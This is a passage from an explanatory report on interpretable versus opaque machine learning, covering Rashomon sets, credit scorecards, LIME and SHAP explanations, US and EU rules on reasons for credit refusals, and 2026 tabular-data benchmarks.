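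The theorem relies mainly on its first assumption, which is easy to accept too readily. Semenova and colleagues cite a result that step functions, which like trees give a constant prediction within each region, can approximate any bounded function with a maximum error of the function's range divided by twice the number of steps. Guaranteeing a match within one percentage point for a risk that runs from 0 to 1 therefore takes 50 different values, and the regions that get each value may have complicated shapes. Such a model counts as simple in the theorem, but a judge could not use it from memory. The smoothness assumption also excludes the plain count of mistakes that CORELS minimises, since a tiny change in a score can turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

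Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they also looked for indirect evidence. On 38 public data sets, they estimated the share of all trees up to seven levels deep that came within five percentage points of the best result. Where that share was relatively large (though still only around one tree in 10³⁹), five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five points of each other. This fits the theory, but five points is a generous margin, equal to about 345 extra mistakes among the 6,907 people in the Florida data.

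*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws a rule of thumb from the finding: if several different algorithms perform similarly on a dataset, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist. Different algorithms do perform similarly on the Florida data.

### How noise shrinks the gap

Rudin thinks that large Rashomon sets come from noise in the outcomes. Simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. Suppose a model would be wrong a fraction e of the time if outcomes were perfectly predictable, and that chance then flips each outcome with probability r. The model is now wrong when it was wrong before and the outcome did not flip, or when it was right before and the outcome did flip:

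$$\text{measured error} = e(1-r) + (1-e)r = r + (1-2r)e$$

So noise multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2r. The table compares an opaque model and a readable one, which are wrong 4% and 10% of the time without noise.

| Chance of a flip | Opaque model, % wrong | Readable model, % wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
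| 0.3 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

At r = 0.3, the error rates are similar to those in the Florida study. With 1,000 test cases, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of 2.4 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Testing both models on the same cases makes the estimate of the gap more precise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect it. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.8 to 1.2 points, depending on how often they disagree.

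Whether the gap has really shrunk depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from chance in people's lives, such as whether someone finds a job after release, nobody can predict those flips and the opaque model's advantage is only 2.4 points. But if the flips are errors in the records, such as crimes that the police never connected to anyone, the opaque model still makes six fewer real mistakes per hundred people, and the bad records hide this. Reoffending data surely contain both kinds of noise.

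Rudin adds that noise also affects training. It makes errors vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model fits more chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing simpler models, and a larger share of the models in a simpler class perform about equally well.

### What a constraint can cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the problem without assuming that a good simple model exists. They leave interpretability undefined and suppose only that somebody has sorted the available models into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They then ask what happens when a learning algorithm is restricted to the acceptable ones.

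A learned model's error rate has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error rate of the best model in the class being considered. *Estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a worse model because the data are limited. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, and may raise it by ruling out the best model. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer chances to overfit. Accuracy falls if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, and improves if it rises by less.

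The balance depends on the amount of data. A standard bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data makes the bound a tenth as large. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Class of models | Approximation error | Total error, 500 cases | Total error, 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable only | 12% | 12 + 1 = 13% | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1% |
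| All models | 8% | 8 + 7 = 15% | 8 + 0.7 = 8.7% |

With 500 cases the interpretable model is better by two points, and with 50,000 it is worse by 3.4. An organisation that found no trade-off in a small pilot could therefore find one after collecting more data.

This is compatible with the Rashomon theorem. Dziugaite and colleagues treat an earlier version of that work as the case in which the restriction raises approximation error only slightly. Fazelpour describes the opposite case, in which there is a trade-off because no accurate model is interpretable. An analyst cannot use either account to determine in advance which case applies to a particular data set.

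Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that people decide which models are acceptable without looking at the training data. But the doctors in the pneumonia project objected to some of the curves after seeing them fitted to the data, a situation the mathematics does not cover.

Restricting the form of a rule can also make learning slower. Consider a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a group of conditions that must all hold. Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find it in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. The problem becomes easy if the algorithm may instead write its answer as a series of three-way "or" statements joined by "and". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, however, it must consider up to 64,000 such statements, and few people could read the result. The best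 rule is equally accurate in either form, so the difficulty comes from requiring the shorter one. Short rules for the Florida data were quick to find, but those for larger problems may not be.

### Where the distinction between noisy and clean problems may fail

Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis gives some independent support for Rudin's division between noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending, and non-noisy ones, such as labelling photographs. When the best complex model makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases rather than to the square root of that number. The complex model then needs far fewer cases to overcome this error, which is its main disadvantage.

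But Rudin also says that neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. Noise shrinks the gap between models but doesn't eliminate it unless the outcomes are completely random. With a million test cases, the standard error of each rate in the example falls to about 0.05 percentage points, so a gap of 2.4 points would be unmistakable. Benchmarks on tabular data now test Rudin's claim directly.

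How noisy a problem is also depends on what data people record. Reoffending is very noisy given only age and prior offences. It might be less noisy given detailed records of employment, treatment and housing after release, and a complex model might then find patterns that three rules miss. COMPAS's 137 inputs did not help, but that may only mean its questions or formula were poor.

Noise may also vary between cases, whereas the formula above gives every case the same chance of flipping. If outcomes are nearly certain for some people and close to random for others, and the complex model's advantage is in the first group, averaging over everyone will make the advantage look small even though it is large for the people it affects.

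Some problems belong to both types, such as predicting from a scan whether a healthy patient will develop cancer within five years. The scan is an image, and the outcome is partly chance. Rudin's division does not settle whether a readable model would be accurate enough for such problems.

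## Credit decisions: reasons computed after the model has decided

A defendant with a high COMPAS score may never learn what raised it, but American and European law both entitle people who are refused credit to some explanation. A lender can use a model whose reasons anyone can see, or use an opaque model and generate explanations after it has decided.

### The fat scorecard

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, was building readable models in the 1960s. Bruce Hoadley described these models, called *scorecards*, in his comment on Breiman's paper. A scorecard takes facts about a borrower, such as how often they were more than two months behind on payments in the last six months, divides each into ranges, and assigns points to each range. It then adds up the points, as the pneumonia model does.

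Hoadley had 36 such facts to choose from. Models with 27 to 36 of them all did equally well on the test data, so he kept 27, which required 162 weights. This "Fat Scorecard" beat the 2,000-weight neural network that a colleague had built on the same data. Hoadley then tried adding corrections for interactions between the inputs, but none helped. The company also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare, and the fat scorecard beat the thinner kind that Fair Isaac normally used on all of them. However, he gave no error rates and did not claim that the result would hold on every data set.

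The scorecard could be read line by line, but its weights were unreliable. Only one of the 162 was statistically significant, and Hoadley called their confidence intervals useless. A lender can therefore state exactly how many points an applicant lost for a short credit history without knowing whether a short credit history makes people more likely to default.

Hoadley made the same point about opaque models, arguing that for any model in which some input is important, there is an equally accurate one that doesn't use it. Two banks could refuse the same person and truthfully give different reasons if their models use different inputs.

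### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a public competition for explainable credit models. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 inputs each, and asked entrants to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. About half of the applicants did. FICO asked for explanations but did not require a readable model.

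A team centred on Duke University, which included Rudin, entered an interpretable model anyway. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group gives a probability of default. The model then multiplies the ten probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the total to a final probability. The team also required the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain inputs rise, so that a longer credit history, for example, can never increase it.

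The reasons come directly from the model's arithmetic. One demonstration applicant had a 95.2% risk of default. Late payments contributed the most (1.97 points), followed by length of credit history (1.95). The largest item in the credit history group was an average account age of 48 months or less.

In a longer paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the team compared the model with competing models by training each on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. The table gives the results when all the models used the team's binned inputs.

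| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Single tree (CART) | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four models' scores are too close to separate them. Binning the inputs mattered more than the choice among these models, since XGBoost scored only 0.782 on the raw inputs. The team may not have tuned the rival models very hard, because a random forest seldom ranks people worse than a single tree, as it did here. Still, a bank would notice the difference only if a better-tuned rival outperformed the readable model by a lot.

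The Duke entry won a special recognition award. First place went to an IBM team whose whole model was two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO's judges gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict, a test that favors a model this short. The rules are less good at ranking applicants by risk, which a bank needs to do if it charges riskier borrowers more. When Chen and colleagues ran the same rule-finding method, its accuracy was 71.1%, but its AUC, a measure of ranking, was only 0.621.

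The Duke team doubted that FICO would want to publish a model like theirs, because a lender's formula is worth money. A lender that keeps its formula secret, or whose model nobody can understand, has to find another way to give reasons for its decisions.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real applicant. The features with the largest coefficients become the reasons.

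The answer depends on how widely the copies vary. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 50% for incomes under €30,000 and at 20% for incomes of €30,000 or more, and an applicant earns €28,000. If the copies have incomes between €27,000 and €29,000, they all get the same score, and income appears to have no effect. If their incomes are spread evenly from €20,000 to €36,000 and all copies count equally, the fitted line falls by about 2.6 percentage points for every extra €1,000. In the model itself, raising the applicant's income to €29,000 would leave the estimated risk at 50%, and raising it to €30,000 would cut it to 20%.

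SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings: let the members join one at a time, credit each with the increase their arrival brings, and average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models, with the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings. For n inputs, the share of input i is

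$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from some comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

With two inputs the sum is short. Take an invented loan model in which D is 1 for applicants with high debt, M is 1 for those with missed payments, and both are 0 otherwise:

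$$\text{risk in \%} = 10 + 10D + 15M + 25DM$$

The last term is an interaction, which counts only when someone has both problems. An applicant with both has a 60% risk, compared with 10% for someone with neither, so there are 50 percentage points to divide.

| Order | Debt's share | Missed payments' share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payments first | 35 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22.5 | 27.5 |

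The method credits the whole interaction to whichever input is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half, or 12.5 points. Paying off the debt would improve an applicant's result by 35 points, because it would also remove the interaction. An applicant who sees "debt: 22.5 points" might therefore underestimate the benefit.

FICO's 23 inputs give about 8.4 million combinations to evaluate for each applicant, so SHAP software either samples them or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model, such as trees.

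A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's inputs that turns a refusal into an approval. If the lender in the example approves anyone with a risk under 30%, either clearing the debt (25% risk) or having no missed payments (20%) would have been enough. Both explanations are true, and the program chooses between them using its designer's rule for comparing the size of a debt with a missed payment.

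### How the explanations go wrong

SHAP's explanation depends on the comparison group. The table shows three calculations for the same applicant and model, each using a different person for comparison.

| Comparison person has | Their risk | Debt's share | Missed payments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| High debt only | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payments only | 25% | 35 | 0 |

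In practice SHAP averages over a group of people. If half of the group has neither problem and half has only missed payments, debt gets 28.75 points and missed payments 13.75, so the main reason for the refusal changes to debt. Each of these results correctly answers a different question, but a refused applicant who sees only the result cannot tell which question it answers.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Replacing one input with another person's value can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's score for such a person may be nonsense. The usual remedy is to fill in only values that are plausible given the inputs that stay fixed. But suppose a model uses only income, and everyone's postcode in its data reveals their income exactly. This version of SHAP then attributes half of the income effect to postcode,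 because postcode alone is enough to recover the score, while the simpler version attributes nothing to it. An applicant who asks whether the bank held her address against her would therefore get a different answer depending on which version the bank used.

A dishonest lender can also exploit impossible applicants to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that first check whether an input looks like a real person or like one of the altered copies that the explanation software makes. The models used race or, in a German credit data set, gender to decide about real people, but used something harmless for the copies, and the explanations tended to show only the harmless factor. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists manipulation and impossible inputs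 among the standard criticisms of SHAP.

Honest users also have trouble with explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them said that the methods contradicted each other in their daily work. They had no agreed way to settle these conflicts.

Even perfectly computed attributions may fail to answer the question an applicant cares about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in *PNAS*. Their result covers SHAP and every other attribution method that meets two conditions. The shares it assigns to features must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, and if a model is the sum of two others, its shares must be the sums of theirs. For any class of models flexible enough to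 include ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a little more income would lower the risk.

In the income example, the first model's predicted risk drops from 50% to 20% at €30,000. Suppose a second model keeps the risk at 50% up to €50,000 and predicts lower risks than the first model above that, so that both average 35% over all applicants. For the person who earns €28,000, SHAP attributes 15 percentage points of risk to income in both models. Earning €2,000 more would get them the loan from the first lender but not from the second, and they can't tell from the SHAP value which of the two models their lender uses.

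### What defenders reply

One defence is that these results describe worst cases. The theorem covers models as erratic as a flexible network can be, and lenders' models are usually less erratic. Restricting a model does help answer some questions. If a lender requires that predicted risk never rise with income, applicants at least know that more income cannot hurt them. But both models in the earlier example already meet that requirement, and SHAP values still don't distinguish between them.

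A better reply is that people should test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether €2,000 more would help, a lender can score the same applicant with that amount added. This counterfactual is exact as a statement about the model.

The counterfactual describes only one point, however. If nothing restricts the model, €31,000 might not be enough even though €30,000 would have been. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows more generally that, without assumptions about the model, common explanation methods reveal nothing beyond the prediction itself. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the score can change with the inputs, and SHAP becomes informative on decision trees that are only a few levels deep. The paper conjectures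 that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for everybody only if it is already simple.

If that is right, a lender cannot avoid all restrictions by explaining afterwards. It might need only lighter ones, since a limit on how fast scores change still allows a model far too large to read. The explanation-cards paper builds on this idea by proposing that each explanation come with a card stating what the reader may conclude from it. It also derives the guarantees needed for counterfactuals about loans.

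### What an American lender owes

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender normally has 30 days to respond to a complete application. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, which America's Credit Unions published for its members, the lender cannot just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

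The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give only the principal reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if the applicant would not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

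The CFPB also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a score. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The points below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Average, all applicants |
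|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Time in job | 10 | 30 | 32 |

The applicant's larger shortfall is in time in job when compared with people near the cutoff (20 points, versus 15 for card balances), but in card balances when compared with all applicants (30 points, versus 22 for time in job). So a readable scorecard has the same baseline problem as SHAP, and the regulation permits either answer. The notice has room for four reasons, so both factors would probably appear on it. The choice of baseline matters more for the factors ranked fourth and fifth, because only one of them would be listed.

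In a model that only adds up points, an input's Shapley value is its points minus the average points in the comparison group, which is the same calculation the CFPB uses. SHAP therefore naturally extends the accepted method to models with interactions, where no factor has points of its own. A lender would have to use the version of SHAP that gives zero to unused inputs, because the other version could list a postcode as a reason even if the model never scored it. LIME is riskier because its reasons describe a second model fitted to imitate the lender's, and the two may not match. A single counterfactual seems unsuitable because, for the applicant with debt and missed payments, it would mention only one of the two, and the CFPB forbids leaving out a principal reason.

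In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for them. In a second circular a year later, it said that lenders may not tick reasons on its sample form that do not match what their AI used (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

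The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, mainly the end of liability for policies that are neutral on paper but discriminatory in effect. Two organisations sued over those changes in October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. As of late 2026, a lender with an opaque model must still give specific and accurate reasons, but has less official guidance on how to find them.

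Reasons can meet these rules and still be of little use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a notice that lists "too many accounts open" as a reason for denial when the same model approved somebody else with just as many. They also describe a credit report that listed a customer's low card usage as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a weakness, which left the customer unsure whether to borrow more or less. To address this, Chen and colleagues searched for rules without exceptions. For one applicant, they found that all 700 people with an external risk score below 63 and more than 73% of their revolving credit in use had been predicted to be high risk. A rule like that could accompany an opaque model too, but it covers only the cases the lender has already seen.

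### What a European lender owes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator turned away a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed the rest as a trade secret. An expert for the court in Vienna thought the company should give CK her data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers so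 that she could check this information.

The Court took a different view. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. Glenn Rodriguez had no comparable way to learn what difference the wrong answer on his COMPAS form had made.

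The Court's suggestion about different data comes close to describing counterfactuals. A single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because it may leave out some of the data the model used. A list of SHAP values covers the data but does not reliably show what a change would achieve. A lender with an opaque model could reasonably send both. LIME again looks weakest, since it is hard to present a linear approximation of the model as the procedure "actually applied". A lender with a scorecard could easily produce all of these statements, though publishing the scorecard alone would presumably fail for the same reason as publishing an algorithm.

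The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Since 20 November 2026, a new Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers broader rights. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review whenever their assessment involved any automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation.

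Knowing the reasons for a refusal is not enough to challenge it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP result is disputing an approximation rather than the model itself. This criticism is fair to LIME but less so to SHAP, whose exact values are calculated from the model's own outputs, and it does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked against the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes the stronger objection that explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest a decision. It argues that a lender who cannot support a challenge in other ways should perhaps not automate the decision.

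Mistaken records are the clearest case, because all three methods take the applicant's data as given. If a bank has wrongly recorded missed payments, SHAP will correctly show that they raised her score, and only she can see that they never happened. She then needs someone with the power to correct the record and run the model again. Colorado will require something close to this from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a bank that uses AI to deny a loan will have to show the customer all the data it used and provide a way to fix mistakes.

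## Benchmarks on tables of data: how large the accuracy gap is in 2026

Interpretable models predicted about as well as the opaque models researchers compared them with on data about pneumonia deaths, reoffending in Florida and FICO's loan applications. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, and researchers have more reason to publish an interpretable model when it does well. Benchmarks reduce both problems by testing many methods on many tables under the same rules.

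### Comparisons that found little or no gap

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 data sets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. Because a method's accuracy depends on its settings, such as the number of trees, they tried many settings for each method, for 68,500 runs in total. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This shows that an additive model isn't necessarily less accurate, but an opaque model could still be more accurate on some tables, and 20 is a small sample of the tables people use.

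*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used many more tables, 216, but compared 16 interpretable methods only with each other. Nine methods predicted numbers on 137 tables, and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on the other 79. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, clearly did best at predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for yes-or-no outcomes. A table's properties, such as its size and how close its patterns are to straight lines, helped predict which method would do best for numbers but not for yes-or-no outcomes.

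Their study affects how to read benchmarks of the accuracy gap, though it doesn't measure the gap itself. The gap on each task depends on the best interpretable model for that task. A benchmark whose only strong interpretable model is an EBM will overstate the gap on tasks where a short decision tree would have predicted better. For yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can't know in advance which tasks those are.

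Trying several interpretable methods takes computing time. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models, with few terms or branches, took much longer to train than standard ones. One of the 16 methods searches for a provably optimal decision tree, much as CORELS does for rule lists. One drawback of these methods is therefore longer training time, which an organisation can usually accept more easily than wrong predictions.

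### How a tabular foundation model predicts

The opaque models that now lead the benchmarks are *tabular foundation models*, neural networks already trained on a huge number of other tables. They make predictions on a new table without any further training, whereas an EBM or a boosted-tree model is trained from scratch on each one. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's leaderboards, reports that TabPFN's second version was trained on about 100 million tables.

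Those tables were artificial. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, trained their version entirely on synthetic data, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give a recipe for producing such data:

1. Draw a random network of causes, in which, say, A affects B and C, and B and C affect D.
2. Give each link a random formula, feed in random numbers, and record the results as the rows of a table.
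3. Choose some of the quantities as visible columns and one as the outcome, and leave the rest hidden.
4. Throw the table away if nothing in it helps to predict the outcome.

During training, the network is given the outcomes for some rows of each table and predicts the rest. After training on enough tables, it becomes good at inferring missing outcomes from labelled examples in general.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 past patients and wants a prediction for a new one. It feeds all 2,001 rows into the network together. In TabICLv2, the model that Cheng and colleagues built on, the network first compares the values within each column and then the columns within each row. It compresses every row into a list of numbers, compares the new patient's list with the 2,000 labelled ones, and outputs a probability. The network's weights don't change. Language models do something similar when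 they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

This makes the model opaque in an unusual way. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, has 220 million weights, too many for anyone to follow. Even someone who understood them all would find no rule about pneumonia, and no asthma term to edit like the one in the GAM, because the weights were fixed before the network saw any patients. Any connection between asthma and survival exists only in the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes the hospital's table.

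Researchers have begun to study those numbers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports traces of intermediate steps when TabPFN works on arithmetic problems, though it describes such models as very poorly understood in general. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that models with different designs perform the last step in much the same way, by weighting the labelled rows according to their similarity to the new one. If so, the last step is simple, but how the network measures similarity is hard to explain.

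### What the ratings measure

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a public leaderboard on which developers of these models compete. They went through 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51. Most of the others were duplicates, had quality problems or did not come from a real prediction task. The task is to predict a category in 38 of the 51 data sets and a number in the other 13. For each method that needs tuning, they try the default settings and 200 random combinations, and they also enter a weighted blend of the results on the leaderboard.

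The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Each pair of methods plays a match on each data set, and the one with the lower error wins. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, the share of matches it should win is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a model that leads by 400 is expected to win ten times for each loss, or 91% of the time. TabArena sets the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000.

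In June 2026, according to Codesota, TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1673 and the best EBM entry had 1272. This 401-point lead means TabPFN-3 should win about 91% of their matches. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the full 99-entry leaderboard as it stood in October. The table shows some of these entries, with the share of matches each should win against the EBM. LightGBM is a program for boosted trees, and Kumo-Tabular is another foundation model.

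| Method | Rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 97% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1626 | 89% |
| LightGBM, tuned and blended | 1411 | 71% |
| EBM, tuned and blended | 1254 | – |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 19% |
| Linear model, tuned and blended | 988 | 18% |

TabPFN-3 and the EBM both had slightly lower ratings than in June, presumably because new entries had joined and each rating depends on all the entries. The EBM's rating is for a blend of many EBMs. The best single setting is rated 1220, and a hospital that wanted one set of curves to read might have to accept that rating.

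Several of TabArena's creators, including Erickson and Purucker, now work at Prior Labs, so the company reports its success on a test that its own employees helped design. That is a reason for caution, but the benchmark's code is public, and models from other developers currently hold the top places.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings don't measure the size of each win. A model that ranked one more pair of patients correctly in every ten thousand than its rivals, on every data set, would win every match and get a very high rating, even though the improvement would be too small for any hospital to notice.

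### The gap in errors

TabArena also reports how much each method's error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each data set. In October the figure was 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. LightGBM should beat the EBM in 71% of matches, but its figure is only 3.5 percentage points lower.

A rough conversion into AUC makes these percentages easier to judge. On the classification tables alone, the figures are 22.1% for the EBM, 19.3% for LightGBM and 9.2% for TabPFN-3.5. Suppose the best method on some data set has an AUC of 0.900, so it misorders 10% of pairs. With these average percentages, the AUC on that data set would be about 0.890 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.876 for LightGBM and 0.872 for the EBM. Out of every thousand pairs, the EBM would misorder about 18 more than TabPFN-3.5 and about four more than LightGBM.

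Even this may exaggerate the typical difference, because a small improvement can be a large percentage of a tiny error. Raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error but corrects the ranking of only one pair in a thousand. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that two data sets with such tiny errors account for most of the difference in average error between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival model from Google.

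The best comparison of plain accuracy is in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), which covers many methods on four collections of classification tables, with 386 tests in total. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees.

| Collection | Tables | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
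|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 |

Averaged over all 386 tests, the EBM is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than CatBoost and 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, or 35 more wrong predictions per thousand cases. Until recently, the gap with CatBoost would have been a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. TabICLv2 is no longer the strongest foundation model. By October, TabPFN-3.5 was almost 300 rating points ahead of it on TabArena.

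Eisenberg and colleagues gave each method at most 1,600 training rows, so the gap may differ on full-sized tables. Foundation models used to perform best with little data. The version of TabPFN available when TabArena started in 2025 could handle only 10,000 training rows. Its successor can handle a million, and Prior Labs' own results show a bigger rating lead over LightGBM on tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows than on smaller ones.

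The gap is wider when the outcome is a number. On TabArena's 13 regression tables, switching to the best method would cut the EBM's error by 16.4%, LightGBM's by 10.6% and TabPFN-3.5's by only 2.8%. Eisenberg and colleagues found the same pattern on 119 other tables, where the typical error, as a fraction of the outcome's spread, was 0.60 for the EBM, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2. Switching to another interpretable method seems unlikely to close much of this gap, since Billa and colleagues found EBMs among the best interpretable methods for predicting numbers.

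### New hospitals, later years and larger tables

TabArena splits its data at random into training and test rows. That suits a bank checking its old transactions for fraud, but organisations often want predictions for later periods or new groups. A *temporal* test uses rows recorded after all the training rows, as when a bank tries to catch next month's fraud. A *grouped* test uses rows from groups that are missing from the training data, such as patients at a hospital that has just adopted the model.

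*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes both kinds of test, with 142 data sets of about 100 to 1,000,000 training rows. It compared 11 models, three of them foundation models. The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, and were competitive on temporal tests with up to 100,000 rows. They lost to tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks on grouped data and on very large tables. The result for large tables was partly due to two of the three foundation models not running on tables above 100,000 rows and receiving the score of a default random forest instead.

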